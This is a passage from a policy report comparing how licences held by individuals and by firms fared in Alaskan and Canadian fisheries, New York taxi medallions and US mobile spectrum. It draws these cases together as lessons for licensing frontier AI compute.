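| Northeast groundfish | 5% of permits and 15.5% of total catch rights | Does not limit the share of any single kind of fish |
| Pacific groundfish, except whiting | 2.7% | A court upheld it in 2020 |

Three companies could hold all the surfclam quota without breaking the 35% limit. If they held 35%, 35% and 30%, the Herfindahl index would be 3,350. Leasing would allow two companies to catch the entire quota.

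The Pacific limit is low partly because regulators wanted to protect small owner-operators and fishing communities. Pacific Choice Seafood, which had to give up quota, argued that the regulators should have considered only whether a company could control the market, which would have justified a higher limit. The court accepted the regulators' broader purpose.

It can also be hard to tell who controls each holder. In the Gulf of Mexico, one owner can have interests in several quota accounts, and the public cannot easily see which accounts belong together. In New England, Blue Harvest, a company owned by a private investment firm, bought 12 boats and 27 permits in 2020 for $25 million. Two years later it held 12% of the region's total groundfish catch rights, not counting any quota it leased from others. The limit was 15.5%. Blue Harvest went bankrupt in 2023, owing money to more than 2,200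 creditors, including fishers and local suppliers.

Crews have often suffered much of the harm from consolidation. Crew jobs on surfclam boats fell from about 600 when quota began in 1990 to about 250 seven years later. Many owners of the remaining boats leased extra quota, and they often deducted the lease fees before paying crews their share. Fewer boats can also mean less waste, so the job losses partly result from the efficiency that quota was meant to achieve.

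### Owner-operators on Canada's Atlantic coast

In 1979 Canada's fisheries department adopted a fleet-separation policy for the Atlantic inshore fishery, which uses boats less than 65 feet long. The policy stopped fish processors from acquiring inshore licences, although companies that already had them could keep them. In 1989 the department added an owner-operator policy, which required licence holders to fish in person.

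Some processors got around both policies by using fishers as nominees. A processor would pay for a licence and put it in a fisher's name. In return, the fisher would sign a contract promising the catch to the processor and letting it decide who would get the licence next. The department calls such a contract a controlling agreement. Because Canadian licences are not legally property that a holder can sell, the holder asks the department to reissue the licence to someone else. A company that controls this request effectively owns the licence.

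In 2007 the department gave licence holders seven years to end these agreements. Kirby Elson, a Labrador fisher who had a controlling agreement with two processing companies, asked for an exemption and went to court when the minister refused. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against him in 2019. Parliament strengthened the Fisheries Act the same year, and since April 2021 regulations have prohibited inshore licence holders from giving anyone else control of their licences.

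Canada therefore took more than 40 years to turn the fleet-separation policy into a binding regulation. During that time, official lists of licence holders would have made the fleet look more independent than it was. Controlling agreements were private, so the lists did not show how many fishers were working for a processor. Fishers had a reason to sign these agreements, because a licence could cost more than a young person could borrow from a bank. The regulations still allow processors to lend to fishers, as long as the loan does not give the processor control of the licence.

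### Companies and leasing in British Columbia

On the Pacific coast, processors and investors can generally hold licences and quota without fishing and lease them to people who fish. British Columbia introduced halibut quota in 1991, four years before Alaska.

There is a good economic case for this freedom. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council explains that trading moves quota to the people who can catch fish most cheaply, and that leasing lets them adjust to a new catch limit without permanently buying or selling quota. Skilled crews can specialise in fishing while someone else provides the capital. A company can also survive a bad season more easily than a single fisher, and it need not find a buyer for its quota when someone retires.

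Before 1991, boats in British Columbia's halibut fishery raced to catch as much as they could in a season that had shrunk to six days. Quota gave them guaranteed shares, so they could spread their fishing over most of the year. Casey and colleagues (1995) found that the proportion of halibut sold fresh, which brings a better price than frozen fish, rose from 42% to 94%. Guaranteed shares can end a race whether companies or owner-operators hold them. Alaska also replaced its brief halibut openings with a long season, while requiring most people who later bought quota to be on board when it was fished.

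Working fishers bore most of the costs of leasing. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2009), Pinkerton and Edwards reported that holders leased out 79% of British Columbia's halibut quota in 2006, up from 19% in 1993, and that lease fees came to more than 70% of the value of the catch. Bruce Turris, who helped design the quota system, disputed their analysis in a published reply.

If the lease fee is 70%, a boat that lands $10,000 worth of halibut has $3,000 left for fuel, bait, repairs and wages. In Alaska, where quota holders typically kept 50% to 60%, the same boat would have $4,000 to $5,000. This comparison is closer than the one between Canada's two coasts because the two fisheries catch the same species in neighbouring waters. But the figures come from different years, and the Alaskan ones are partly self-reported by fishers. Alaska's fishery is also not purely owner-operator, because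 it has a hired-skipper exemption.

High lease fees can affect safety too. The council cites research on Tasmanian rock lobster which found that fishers who leased quota were willing to take greater risks than those who owned it. In Alaska, most skippers hired by individuals also have quota of their own, which may reduce this problem and gives them a reason to care about the future of the fish stock.

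The fisheries committee of Canada's House of Commons examined the Pacific system in *West Coast Fisheries: Sharing Risks and Benefits* (2019). Fishers told the committee that lease fees left them and their crews with too little to live on, and that young people could not afford to buy in. Industry representatives warned that owner-operator rules could destroy the value of existing investments. The committee recommended moving towards owner-operator rules designed for British Columbia and ending sales of licences and quota to foreign owners, subject to Canada's legal and trade obligations.

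The committee could not determine how much of the quota foreigners already owned, because the government had not collected full information on the companies' real owners. It called for a public database of those owners. It examined the subject again, this time for the whole country, in *Foreign Ownership and Corporate Concentration of Fishing Licences and Quota* (2023).

Lease fees are better evidence of the ownership rules' effects than fishers' incomes on the two coasts, because they directly measure how much of the catch's value goes to someone who did not fish for it. Incomes also depend on which species each fleet catches. The Atlantic inshore fleet depends heavily on lobster, which became far more valuable in the 2010s, and most lobster fishers work under limits on traps and seasons instead of individual quota. British Columbia's fleet suffered from the decline of salmon. An Atlantic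 lobster fisher might therefore have earned more than a Pacific salmon fisher even if both coasts had used the same rules.

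## New York City taxi medallions

New York City has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937. Each cab needs a medallion, a metal plate fixed to the bonnet, and for 80 years the city reserved some medallions for individuals and the rest for companies. Both kinds of cab charged the same fares on the same streets, which allows an unusually close comparison of licences held by individuals and by firms. The value of a medallion rose from almost nothing to more than $1 million, then fell to about $100,000.

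### The law of 1937

During the Depression, New York had so many taxis that drivers could hardly earn a living. The number peaked at 21,000 in 1931, according to Schaller and Gilbert's *Villain or Bogeyman* (1996). The Haas Act of 1937 stopped the city from issuing new licences. Existing holders could renew theirs automatically and sell them to any buyer the city approved. The limit began at 13,595 cabs, but owners let some licences lapse, and by the late 1940s only 11,787 were left. The number stayed there until 1996.

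Medallions came in two classes, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which the city set up to study the later crisis. Each independent medallion had to belong to one person, while corporate medallions came in groups of two or more. Local law reserved 42% of the 11,787 medallions, or about 4,950, for individuals, and sales had to preserve that ratio.

The Act let officials add cabs if the public needed them, but they never used this power, and a 1971 rewrite of the law removed it. Song (2018), in *New York City Medallion Market's Rise, Fall, and Regulation Implications*, quotes the legal scholar Katrina Wyman, who found no evidence that the drafters meant to create valuable property.

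### From $2,500 to $1 million

At first medallions had no market price, and many owners did not think them worth the $10 annual renewal fee. Demand for taxis recovered after the Second World War, and by 1947 buyers of used cabs were paying up to $2,500 extra for the medallion. Song compiled later prices largely from the records of the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which has regulated the industry since 1971. The averages below are not adjusted for inflation.

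| Year | Independent ($ thousand) | Corporate ($ thousand) | Medallions sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Not recorded |
| 1964 | 26 | 34 | 290 |
| 1971 | 25 | 10 | 430 |
| 1984 | 76 | 66 | 1,591 |
| 1994 | 156 | 214 | 396 |
| 2004 | 278 | 316 | 440 |
| 2008 | 550 | 747 | 383 |
| 2013 | 904 | 1,162 | 87 |
| 2014 | 978 | 1,127 | 84 |
| 2016 | 479 | 600 | 17 |
| 2017 | 285 | 250 | 78 |

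As prices rose, owners became less willing to sell. They sold 13.5% of all medallions in 1984 but less than 1%, or 87 medallions, in 2013. Those 87 sales helped set the value of more than 13,000 other medallions, many of which were collateral for loans.

### How owners became landlords

In the early 1970s, two-thirds of the large taxi fleets closed, partly because a strong drivers' union had won better pay. They sold medallions to pairs of drivers, who formed two-cab companies called "minifleets", split the shares equally and drove one cab each. This was the cheaper way for a driver to become an owner, because corporate medallions cost less than half as much as independent ones in 1971. In 1981, shareholders still drove most of the 4,700 minifleet cabs.

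The Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) legalised leasing in 1979. A driver who leases a cab pays a flat fee and keeps the remaining fares, and so bears the risk of a bad day. Schaller and Gilbert compared 1981, when most fleet drivers earned a commission, with 1986, when most leased. Fleet owners' comparable income per shift rose by 72%. Drivers' cash pay rose by 16%, but they worked about 15% longer and lost nearly all their benefits.

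Leasing also gave minifleet owners a reason to keep their medallions after they stopped driving. By the end of the 1980s, nearly all minifleet drivers were leasing their cabs. Many independent owners also leased out their cabs, and by 1990 owners drove only 52% of independent cabs. The TLC responded by requiring anyone who bought an independent medallion after January 6, 1990, to drive the cab. Within a few years, owners were driving about three-quarters of independent cabs.

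The rule requiring owners of independent medallions to drive probably lowered the price of those medallions, because it kept out investors who did not want to drive. Corporate medallions cost 6% less than independent ones in 1988 but 38% more in 1994. The rule therefore made it easier for drivers to buy a medallion but gave them less freedom later. By 2014 it required at least 210 shifts a year, according to the New York City Council (2014). One owner, who had hoped to live on the lease income, told NYCity News Service that after he turned 62 he would have to keep driving 150 shifts a year or sell.

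Owners drove 29% of New York's cabs in 2005, according to the DC Office of the Chief Financial Officer's *Taxicab Briefing Note*. If nearly all of those owner-driven cabs were independent, owners were still driving roughly 70% of the independent cabs. But the legal form of ownership was changing. The City of New York's *June 2014 Medallion Sales Chart* records two transfers of independent medallions from individuals to limited liability companies.

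### Borrowing against the price

Most drivers needed a loan to buy a medallion. After the Taxi and Limousine Commission raised fares by 22% in 1987, the price of a medallion rose from $100,000 to $125,000 by the end of the year. The monthly payment on a new loan stayed at $1,490 because lenders extended the term from seven years to ten. Schaller and Gilbert saw the unchanged payment as evidence that new buyers still benefited from higher fares. It also shows how easier credit can support a higher price.

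By the 2010s, the typical loan in the court cases the Task Force examined charged 3% to 4% interest and came due after three or four years. But the lender set the monthly payments as if the borrower had 25 to 30 years to repay, which left most of the debt to refinance when the loan came due.

Suppose a driver borrowed $600,000 in 2013 at 4%, with payments calculated over 30 years. The driver would pay about $2,860 a month and still owe $555,000 after four years. If prices had kept rising, the lender would probably have offered a new loan. But the average independent medallion sold for $285,000 in 2017, so selling at that price would have left the driver $270,000 in debt.

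Federal investigators found that three credit unions had often based loans on inflated medallion prices instead of borrowers' ability to repay. Mohammed Hoque, who earned about $30,000 a year, bought a medallion in 2014 with a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million.

Expected growth in lease income could justify peak prices. Based on a 2012 TLC document, Song estimates that an owner could earn $30,000 to $80,000 a year by leasing out a medallion. At a discount rate of 8%, that income is worth $375,000 to $1 million if it stays constant, and $750,000 to $2 million if it grows by 4% a year. Someone who paid $1.16 million in 2013 was therefore relying on growth or accepting a return below 8%.

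### A substitute outside the limit

A medallion gives its holder the exclusive right to pick up people who hail a cab on the street in the busiest parts of Manhattan. It never protected taxis from cars that customers booked in advance, and the city did not limit the number of those cars. By 1990–91, booked cars carried more New Yorkers from Manhattan to the airports than taxis did. Medallion prices kept rising anyway, probably because booking a car was too slow for most short trips.

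App-based companies, which arrived in 2011, removed much of that disadvantage. Their cars needed a TLC licence, which set standards but did not limit the number of cars until 2018. The city had about 130,000 licensed hire cars by March 2018, nearly ten times the number of medallions. Taxi trips fell from 485,000 a day in 2014 to 296,000 in early 2018, when the app companies were making 600,000 a day.

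Official figures initially did not show the fall in medallion prices. An article carried by VI Consortium in November 2014 explained that New York officials had left most sales out of their calculations. By 2016 almost no one was buying, so even accurate averages were a poor guide to what most owners could get for their medallions.

Medallion owners sued, but their medallions did not give them a right to be free of competition from services like Uber. Three federal appeals courts have rejected claims that legalising such services takes taxi companies' property without compensation, according to the Federalist Society's *Does Legalizing Uber and Lyft "Take" The Property Of Taxi Companies?* Jacobs's *Distressed Drivers* (2022) recounts that New York owners also failed to win damages.

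A limit on licences protects their value only while customers cannot get a similar service from someone who doesn't need one of those licences. Efficiency gains in AI training could provide such a substitute for licensed compute.

### Who bore the losses

Someone who bought an independent medallion in 1995 paid about $170,000. In 2017 the medallion was still worth more than that, and the owner had earned 22 years of income from it. Someone who bought at the 2014 average price had lost almost $700,000 by 2017. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman 2017) describes a driver who, with a partner, had paid $910,013 for a medallion he expected to finance his retirement. These late buyers were in Tullock's transitional gains trap, although the city had not abolished the limit on medallions.

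Even owners who had bought their medallions cheaply could get into trouble by borrowing against the rising price and spending the money. An owner who did this before the price fell could end up with as much debt as a recent buyer. The federal investigators criticised some of these loans too. Late buying alone does not explain how many owners got into trouble, since Song's figures include only about 3,000 sales and newly issued medallions from 2005 to 2014, equal to less than a quarter of all medallions.

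Corporate medallion prices rose and fell more sharply than independent ones. Between 1988 and 2013, the average price of a corporate medallion rose almost tenfold, compared with sevenfold for an independent medallion. By 2017, corporate prices had fallen 79% from their peak and independent prices had fallen 71%.

But independent owners were much more likely than corporate owners to lose their medallions. From late 2014 to the end of 2017, Song counts 62 foreclosures on independent medallions and 15 on corporate ones. If independent medallions were 42% of the total, lenders foreclosed on them at nearly six times the corporate rate. The numbers are small, and the records may miss some fleet medallions involved in bankruptcies. Large fleets could fail too. Evgeny Freidman's companies once owned 800 medallions, and in 2017 a hedge fund company bought dozens that lenders had seized from him, for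 about $186,000 each.

For an owner-driver, the medallion was both a job and a large part of the family's savings. Some had to put up their homes as collateral to refinance. In a TLC survey of about 450 owner-drivers, the median debt was $499,000, with payments of $2,600 a month. The Task Force found no reliable figures on how much fleets and investors had borrowed, so it could not compare their debts with those of owner-drivers. By early 2020, more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy.

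Lenders also lost heavily. The three credit unions held about $1 billion in medallion loans when they failed, and their collapse cost the federal insurance fund an estimated $765.5 million.

### Loans, auctions and apps

Writers disagree about what caused the crisis. Song blames competition from the apps. The Task Force also emphasises speculation, risky lending and weak oversight, while Brooklyn Eagle's *How are yellow taxis doing in 2025* stresses that the city marketed medallions as foolproof investments.

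Competition best explains why taxi income fell. Lending cannot explain the loss of almost 40% of daily trips or the collapse of medallion prices in Chicago. In 2014, a seven-mile taxi ride in Chicago cost about $26 with a tip, more than twice the price of the same trip on Uber's cheapest service.

Low interest rates, lax lending and buyers' expectations of further gains are plausible reasons why medallion prices were so high when they started to fall. Competition does not explain the high prices, because the average price of an independent medallion rose by 49% between 2011 and 2014, when the apps were already operating in New York. The same three factors also explain why the fall in price ruined so many owners instead of just making them poorer.

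The city's auctions probably had the smallest effect on the price. The last three, between November 2013 and March 2014, added 400 medallions, increasing the supply by about 3%. But they brought in new buyers when prices were at their peak and raised about $359 million for the city. The city was promoting and selling medallions while also regulating the industry that gave them value.

### Relief and new owners

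The city first tried to help owners by allowing more buyers into the market. In 2016 the TLC repealed the rule requiring owners to drive, and in 2017 the city let companies buy independent medallions. This ended an 80-year separation between the two classes of medallion within three years of the peak. Letting investors buy might have helped owners who wanted to sell, but it removed the protection for future owner-drivers.

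In March 2021 the city announced $65 million to help restructure loans, less than a fifth of what it had raised in its last auctions. Lenders continued to seize medallions, including 253 in the three months from November, according to THE CITY, a local news site. Drivers went on hunger strike until the city agreed in November 2021 to guarantee restructured loans, lowering drivers' monthly payments.

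The relief programme is open to people with an interest in six or fewer medallions, so it excludes large fleets. The City of New York reports more than $476 million in debt forgiveness under the programme. That is under 4% of the roughly $12 billion in market value that medallions have lost since the peak, though much of that value was an unrealised gain for owners who had paid far less.

MarbleGate, a hedge fund, now has one of the largest holdings. It owns more than 2,000 medallions, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026). That is about 15% of the total and by itself adds roughly 217 points to the Herfindahl index.

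### Medallions in 2026

The average medallion price fell to a low of $79,106 in May 2021 and recovered to $137,330 a year later, according to Daus's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. In October 2026 it was around $100,000, which implies an extra profit of only about $8,000 a year at an 8% discount rate.

Infobae's *Nueva York evalúa aumentar la tarifa de los taxis amarillos* (2026) reports that many drivers cannot afford a medallion and a car, so leasing remains common. Between late 2022 and May 2026, operating costs rose by 24% for drivers who lease but fell by about 6% for those who own both car and medallion, according to World Journal's *黃色計程車 營運成本4年漲16% 司機年收估沒6萬*. Lower loan payments were one reason for the fall.

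The city has also limited hire cars, the substitute for medallion taxis. It paused most new hire-car licences in 2018 and issued only 1,241 in the year to January 2026, nearly all for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *License Pause Report* (2026). But more than 100,000 hire cars were already licensed, so the pause has not made medallions scarce in the way they once were.

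Driverless taxis could be a second substitute, but they do not yet carry passengers in New York. Clubic's *New York va-t-elle autoriser les robotaxis Waymo dans ses rues ?* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had permits to test eight cars, which expired on March 31, 2026, and that neither the city nor the state renewed them. Governor Kathy Hochul had already withdrawn a plan to allow commercial services elsewhere in the state after drivers' unions lobbied against it. A bill in Congress would reduce the power of cities and states to regulate driverless cars. If it passes, New York may be unable to keep Waymo out, and medallions could lose more of their scarcity value.

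## Radio spectrum licences held by companies

Mobile phone networks resemble frontier compute more closely than fishing boats or taxis do. A national network costs billions of dollars, and only a few large companies own one. To operate it, they need licences to use the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues these licences. Each covers a band of frequencies in a particular area, and the width of the band, measured in megahertz (MHz), limits how much data a tower can send at once.

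Somebody has to ration radio frequencies because two companies that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. But factories can keep making more chips, so a fixed limit on compute would be entirely a government's choice.

### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

In 1981 the FCC decided to license two mobile phone companies in each area, one a local telephone company and the other an outsider. When several companies applied, officials compared their plans at a hearing and gave the winner a free licence. Gregson writes in *Cellular licenses* that one company applying in the 30 largest markets sent the FCC 240 cartons of binders. A hearing could cost an applicant several hundred thousand dollars and last more than a year, and some decisions depended on a single transmitter site.

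Telephone companies had few rivals for their half of the licences and usually settled with them, so most started service before the other licensee in their area. But hearings did not keep every small company out. McCaw Cellular, a little-known applicant in the early 1980s, grew to serve more than 2.5 million customers in 114 markets, according to RCR Wireless.

In 1984 the FCC switched to lotteries for mobile phone licences in all but the 30 largest markets, which made applying cheap. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 Congressional Budget Office study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, reports that the FCC eventually received nearly 400,000 applications. Some winners, including a plumber and a welder who had no intention of building a network, made tens of millions of dollars by reselling their licences, and other companies ended up running many of the networks.

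Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, raised $617 million, and a sale of 99 larger licences that ended in March 1995 raised $7.7 billion. This time the government received much of the licences' value, and the first holders had to earn back what they had paid.

Paying for a licence does not seem to have made companies charge more. The FCC compared prices in New York and Los Angeles, where one of the two licence holders had bought its licence in 1990 and the other had received one free. From 1991 to 1994, the company that had paid charged the same as its rival or less. This fits the theory that customers pay more because licences are scarce, regardless of who collects the extra money.

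### The small-business auction and NextWave

Congress also told the FCC to give small businesses a chance to win licences. The FCC therefore reserved a whole band, the C block, for companies with less than $125 million in yearly revenue and less than $500 million in assets. The auction ended in May 1996, and its 493 licences covered the entire country, with 30 MHz in each area. Large companies could still provide up to 85% of a small bidder's equity, as long as qualifying owners kept control.

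Most bidders received a 25% credit, so a winner that bid $100 million paid $75 million. The credit helps less than it appears to when rivals receive it too. If a licence is worth $75 million to several small companies, each can bid up to $100 million, and their competing bids raise the price until the government recovers the credit.

The FCC also let winners pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Bids reached $1.35 per resident per megahertz, compared with $0.51 in the 1995 sale, and the loans probably encouraged the higher bids. NextWave, the largest winner, bid $4.74 billion for 63 licences but paid only $474 million at the start, according to ABI's *The FCC v. Powers of the Bankruptcy Courts*. Its owners would keep the gain if the licences rose in value, but could default if they fell and leave the government with much of the loss. A bidder willing to take that risk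 could outbid a more careful one.

Many winners in the C block auction could not pay. Musick (2005), in *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services*, written for the CBO, measured the spectrum affected by multiplying each licence's megahertz by the number of people in its area. By this measure, 79% of the C block stayed unused after the auction. All the spectrum in the 1995 sale, which gave small businesses no such help, was available for use within months.

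NextWave declared bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and auctioned them again, along with those of another bankrupt company, for about $16.3 billion, according to Internet News' *FCC to Refund Deposits for NextWave Spectrum*. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that bankruptcy law prohibited the cancellation, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*, and the FCC had to undo the sale.

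In 2004 NextWave gave back 62 of its 95 licences, including some from a later auction, to settle its debt. It sold others to Cingular for $1.4 billion, about half of which went to the FCC, and agreed to sell the rest to Verizon for $3 billion. By then it had held the licences for about seven years. After the court ruling, it maintained only enough of a network to meet the FCC's rules and offered no calls or text messages.

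Smaller winners suffered too. Bertha Coffin, who ran a Kansas telephone company, won C-block licences but could not finance a network. According to RCR Wireless, she blamed the FCC for reselling similar licences at less than $1 per resident, which made lenders doubt the value of hers.

In response, the FCC offered no instalment loans when it resold returned C-block licences in 1999, and it split many of the licences into smaller bands. None of the licences that winning bidders put into use had lapsed by late 2004.

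### Who held the reserved licences later

Small businesses that sold a reserved licence to a large company within five years had to pay a penalty. After five years they could sell freely, and many did. Musick traced how much of the reserved spectrum, weighted by population, had passed to large companies.

| Reserved licences | Share that had gone to large companies by early 2005 |
|---|---|
| C block, 1996 | 25% |
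| F block, 1997 | 59% |
| C-block licences resold in 1999 | 42% |

The figure for the original C block is low mainly because the FCC had taken back more than half of it. All three figures include only licences whose owners Musick could trace, plus NextWave's sales. Because many companies waited out the five years before selling, a review after three years would have missed much of the change.

Three companies made nearly all the F-block purchases. Among the licences still in use and not divided geographically, T-Mobile controlled 29.4% by late 2004, Verizon 22.7% and Cingular, which later took the name AT&T, 7.7%. The Herfindahl index for these licences rose from about 1,050 at the end of the auction to about 1,500. This rise understates the increase in concentration, because the new owners also had large holdings in other bands.

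Musick found that a large company could gain control of a small business's licence either by having the licence assigned to it or by acquiring the business. Omnipoint, for example, held the same four C-block licences in 2004 as it had after the auction, but Deutsche Telekom, T-Mobile's parent, had taken control of them in 2002. The FCC usually has to approve either kind of deal, so it can object to a change of control. But anyone who counted only licence sales, or checked only the names on the licences, would miss a change of control through an acquisition.

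The most successful small companies also eventually became part of larger carriers. MetroPCS had the largest share of the original C-block licences that were still in use in 2004, and Leap, owner of the Cricket brand, was second. T-Mobile merged with MetroPCS in 2013, and AT&T bought Leap in 2014.

### The spectrum cap and the screen that replaced it

The FCC initially set a fixed limit on how much mobile spectrum one company could hold in any area. The limit was 45 MHz of the spectrum covered by the rule, or 55 MHz in rural areas, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review*. The rule covered about 180 MHz, so at least four companies had to share the spectrum in each area.

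*FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reports that Verizon, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream (later T-Mobile) had reached the spectrum cap in several markets by 2001. The Bush administration argued that competition was vigorous and that other rules could stop harmful mergers, according to *Bush administration calls for spectrum cap repeal* (RCR Wireless). The FCC voted 3 to 1 to raise the cap to 55 MHz everywhere and abolish it on January 1, 2003, and said it would review deals case by case instead. Ending the cap removed a barrier to the kind of bidding Gilbert and Newbery described, in which incumbents buy licences to keep newcomers out.

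The new system uses a screen to identify local markets where a deal needs closer study. A deal fails the screen if it would leave one company with about a third or more of the suitable spectrum. It also fails if it would raise the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, by at least 100 points to more than 2,800, or by at least 250 points at any level. Officials can still approve a deal that fails, with or without requiring the company to sell some licences, so they have more discretion than they did under the cap. Three companies could hold all the spectrum with about a third each.

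eWeek's *Tipping the FCCs Cap* (2001) predicted that the number of nationwide carriers would probably stay at six even without the cap. It halved within two decades. The table also shows the lowest possible Herfindahl index if the nationwide carriers served every customer.

| Year | Nationwide carriers | Lowest possible index | Merger since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6 | 1,667 | |
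| 2005 | 4 | 2,500 | Cingular with AT&T Wireless; Sprint with Nextel |
| 2020 | 3 | 3,333 | T-Mobile with Sprint |

In each case the buyer acquired a whole company, and the licences came with it. Ending the cap made these mergers easier, but it was not the only cause. The FCC has since released much more spectrum for mobile use, so it would probably have had to raise a fixed cap anyway. Regulators could still stop a merger. In 2011 the Justice Department sued to prevent AT&T from buying T-Mobile, and AT&T dropped the deal.

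### The attempt to create a fourth carrier

The Justice Department allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint on conditions meant to turn Dish, a satellite television company, into a new fourth carrier. Dish bought Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost Mobile, and promised to build a nationwide 5G network. Dish already had a lot of spectrum but had to build its network while competing with three companies that had finished theirs. Boost had more than 9 million customers when Dish bought it in 2020 and 7.5 million in early 2026.

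Holders of mobile licences must serve a certain share of the population by a deadline or risk losing the licence. These build-out duties discourage companies from buying spectrum just to keep it from rivals or to resell it later. The FCC extended Dish's deadline. SpaceX then complained that Dish "barely uses" some of its spectrum, and the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke the licences, according to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026).

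In August 2025 EchoStar, Dish's parent company, agreed to sell AT&T about 50 MHz of spectrum for $23 billion. According to Bloomberg's *AT&T to Buy EchoStar Spectrum Licenses for About $23 Billion* (2025), the deal was expected to help EchoStar avoid bankruptcy. EchoStar also agreed to sell about 65 MHz to SpaceX for $19.6 billion. SpaceX, which had complained about the unused spectrum, therefore bought more than half of the spectrum EchoStar sold.

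EchoStar later told a court that the FCC had instructed it to sell its licences or have them revoked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026). By selling, EchoStar kept the licences' scarcity value, even though the FCC thought the company had failed to use them properly. If the FCC had revoked and auctioned them, the government would have received the proceeds. Private sales can also transfer far more spectrum value than auctions. The FCC's auction of other mobile spectrum in June 2026 raised only $3.57 billion, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026).

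The FCC (2026) approved EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T and SpaceX on May 12. It required EchoStar to set aside $2.4 billion in case it lost lawsuits brought by tower companies, and it ordered AT&T to start using some of the spectrum years earlier than FCC rules normally require. AT&T's purchase closed in July, and SpaceX's is due to close in 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale*.

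After EchoStar arranged to sell its spectrum, the Justice Department asked a federal judge to release Dish from its promise to run a nationwide network, and the judge agreed (Law360, *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*). Dish Wireless, the subsidiary that built the network, is in bankruptcy and has abandoned its equipment. *Tower Companies Own Thousands of Abandoned Dish Radios* (Neenan, 2026) reports that tower companies and landlords now own the radios, which one analyst estimated at about 24,000. The tower companies are seeking billions of dollars in unpaid rent, which Dish denies owing. On November 4 the judge extended their mediation by two weeks (Neenan, 2026, *Dish Bankruptcy Mediation Extended Two Weeks*). Boost still exists as a brand but runs largely on AT&T's network.

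SpaceX may become the fourth carrier instead. In October it agreed to buy nationwide licences from Grain Management, an investment firm that had acquired them from T-Mobile earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *SpaceX takes aim at US wireless carriers with spectrum acquisition* (2026). The licences cover lower frequencies, which pass through walls more easily and would help SpaceX's satellite phone service reach people indoors. The FCC had not yet approved the sale when SpaceX announced it. SpaceX also plans a network on the ground, which AT&T's chief executive calls "not viable" in TelecomTV's *Spectrum deal advances Starlink’s ‘major mobile carrier’ plan*. AT&T has an interest in discouraging a new rival, but Dish's failure shows that a company needs more than spectrum to become the fourth carrier.

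### Better networks or less competition

Large carriers can spread the cost of a network over more customers and combine more spectrum to offer faster service. If a nationwide network costs $10 billion a year, a carrier with 100 million customers pays $100 per customer, while one with 25 million pays $400. If two carriers with 20 MHz each put all 40 MHz on the same towers, a single phone can reach roughly twice the speed.

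Reserved licences moved to large companies, which is some evidence that these companies could use them more profitably. Musick suggests that large networks may be more efficient, but warns that buying out small rivals could also be profitable because it reduces competition. We cannot tell from the sales alone whether the extra profit would come from efficiency or from reduced competition.

AT&T started using some of EchoStar's spectrum in November 2025, before the purchase closed, and its 5G download speeds rose by up to 80%, according to PhoneArena's *FCC delivers a win for wireless subscribers*. AT&T also agreed to charge Boost less for using its network. Both changes seem to support the argument for scale, but the faster speeds mainly show the benefit of using underused spectrum. They would be stronger evidence for scale if Dish had already been using the spectrum heavily.

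The idle C block shows a similar benefit. Economists cited by Musick estimated that leaving it unused from 1996 to 2003 cost customers $39.2 billion through higher prices and less service. Musick thinks this estimate is probably too high, because about a third of the spectrum was back in use by 1999. The estimate also combines the losses from having less capacity with those from having fewer competitors.

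T-Mobile's history is better evidence that an extra competitor matters. After AT&T's attempt to buy it failed in 2011, T-Mobile dropped two-year contracts and competed aggressively on price. Its later merger with Sprint gave it the spectrum for a fast 5G network but removed a rival. The merger's effect on prices is hard to isolate because the switch to 5G and high inflation followed soon afterwards.

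Investors expect another competitor to reduce the large carriers' profits. When SpaceX announced its October purchase, shares in T-Mobile, Verizon and AT&T fell by around 6%. Some of the fall may reflect a belief that SpaceX will offer a better service, not just force the others to charge less. The three carriers had already formed a joint satellite venture in May, which some analysts see as a response to SpaceX. The threat of a new competitor may therefore have encouraged them to invest, but it also led them to work together.

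## Firm-held and individually held licences compared, and what follows for compute

The table compares the main limited-entry regimes with two compute regimes, US chip export licences and Singapore's limit on data centres. The years show when each regime or policy began.

| Regime | Legal holder | First allocation | Transfer rule and holding limit | Who gained first | Who held later | Time taken |
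|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska salmon permits, 1975 | Persons | Free, by need and past fishing | Free transfer; no leasing | Active fishers | Other persons, fewer of them in nearby villages | 9 years for half to leave their first holders |
| Alaska halibut and sablefish quota, 1995 | Persons and companies | Free, by past catch | Most buyers must fish in person; limits of 0.5% to 1.5% | Boat owners | Mostly later buyers | 14 years for later buyers to hold most halibut quota |
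| Atlantic Canada inshore licences, 1979 | Persons, apart from older company licences | Existing licences continued | Reissue at the holder's request; processors barred | Existing fishers | Some processors, through private contracts | 42 years to a binding ban on those contracts |
| British Columbia halibut quota, 1991 | Persons and companies | Free, to existing licence holders | Sale and leasing | Licence holders | Holders who lease most of it out | 13 years for leasing to rise from 19% to 79% |
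| New York independent medallions, 1937 | Persons | Free, to active cabs | Sale to approved persons; buyers after 1990 had to drive | Cab owners | Indebted owner-drivers, then companies too | 80 years until companies could buy |
| New York corporate medallions, 1937 | Companies | Free, to active cabs | Sale in groups of two or more | Cab owners | Two-driver companies, then owners who leased out their cabs | About 50 years |
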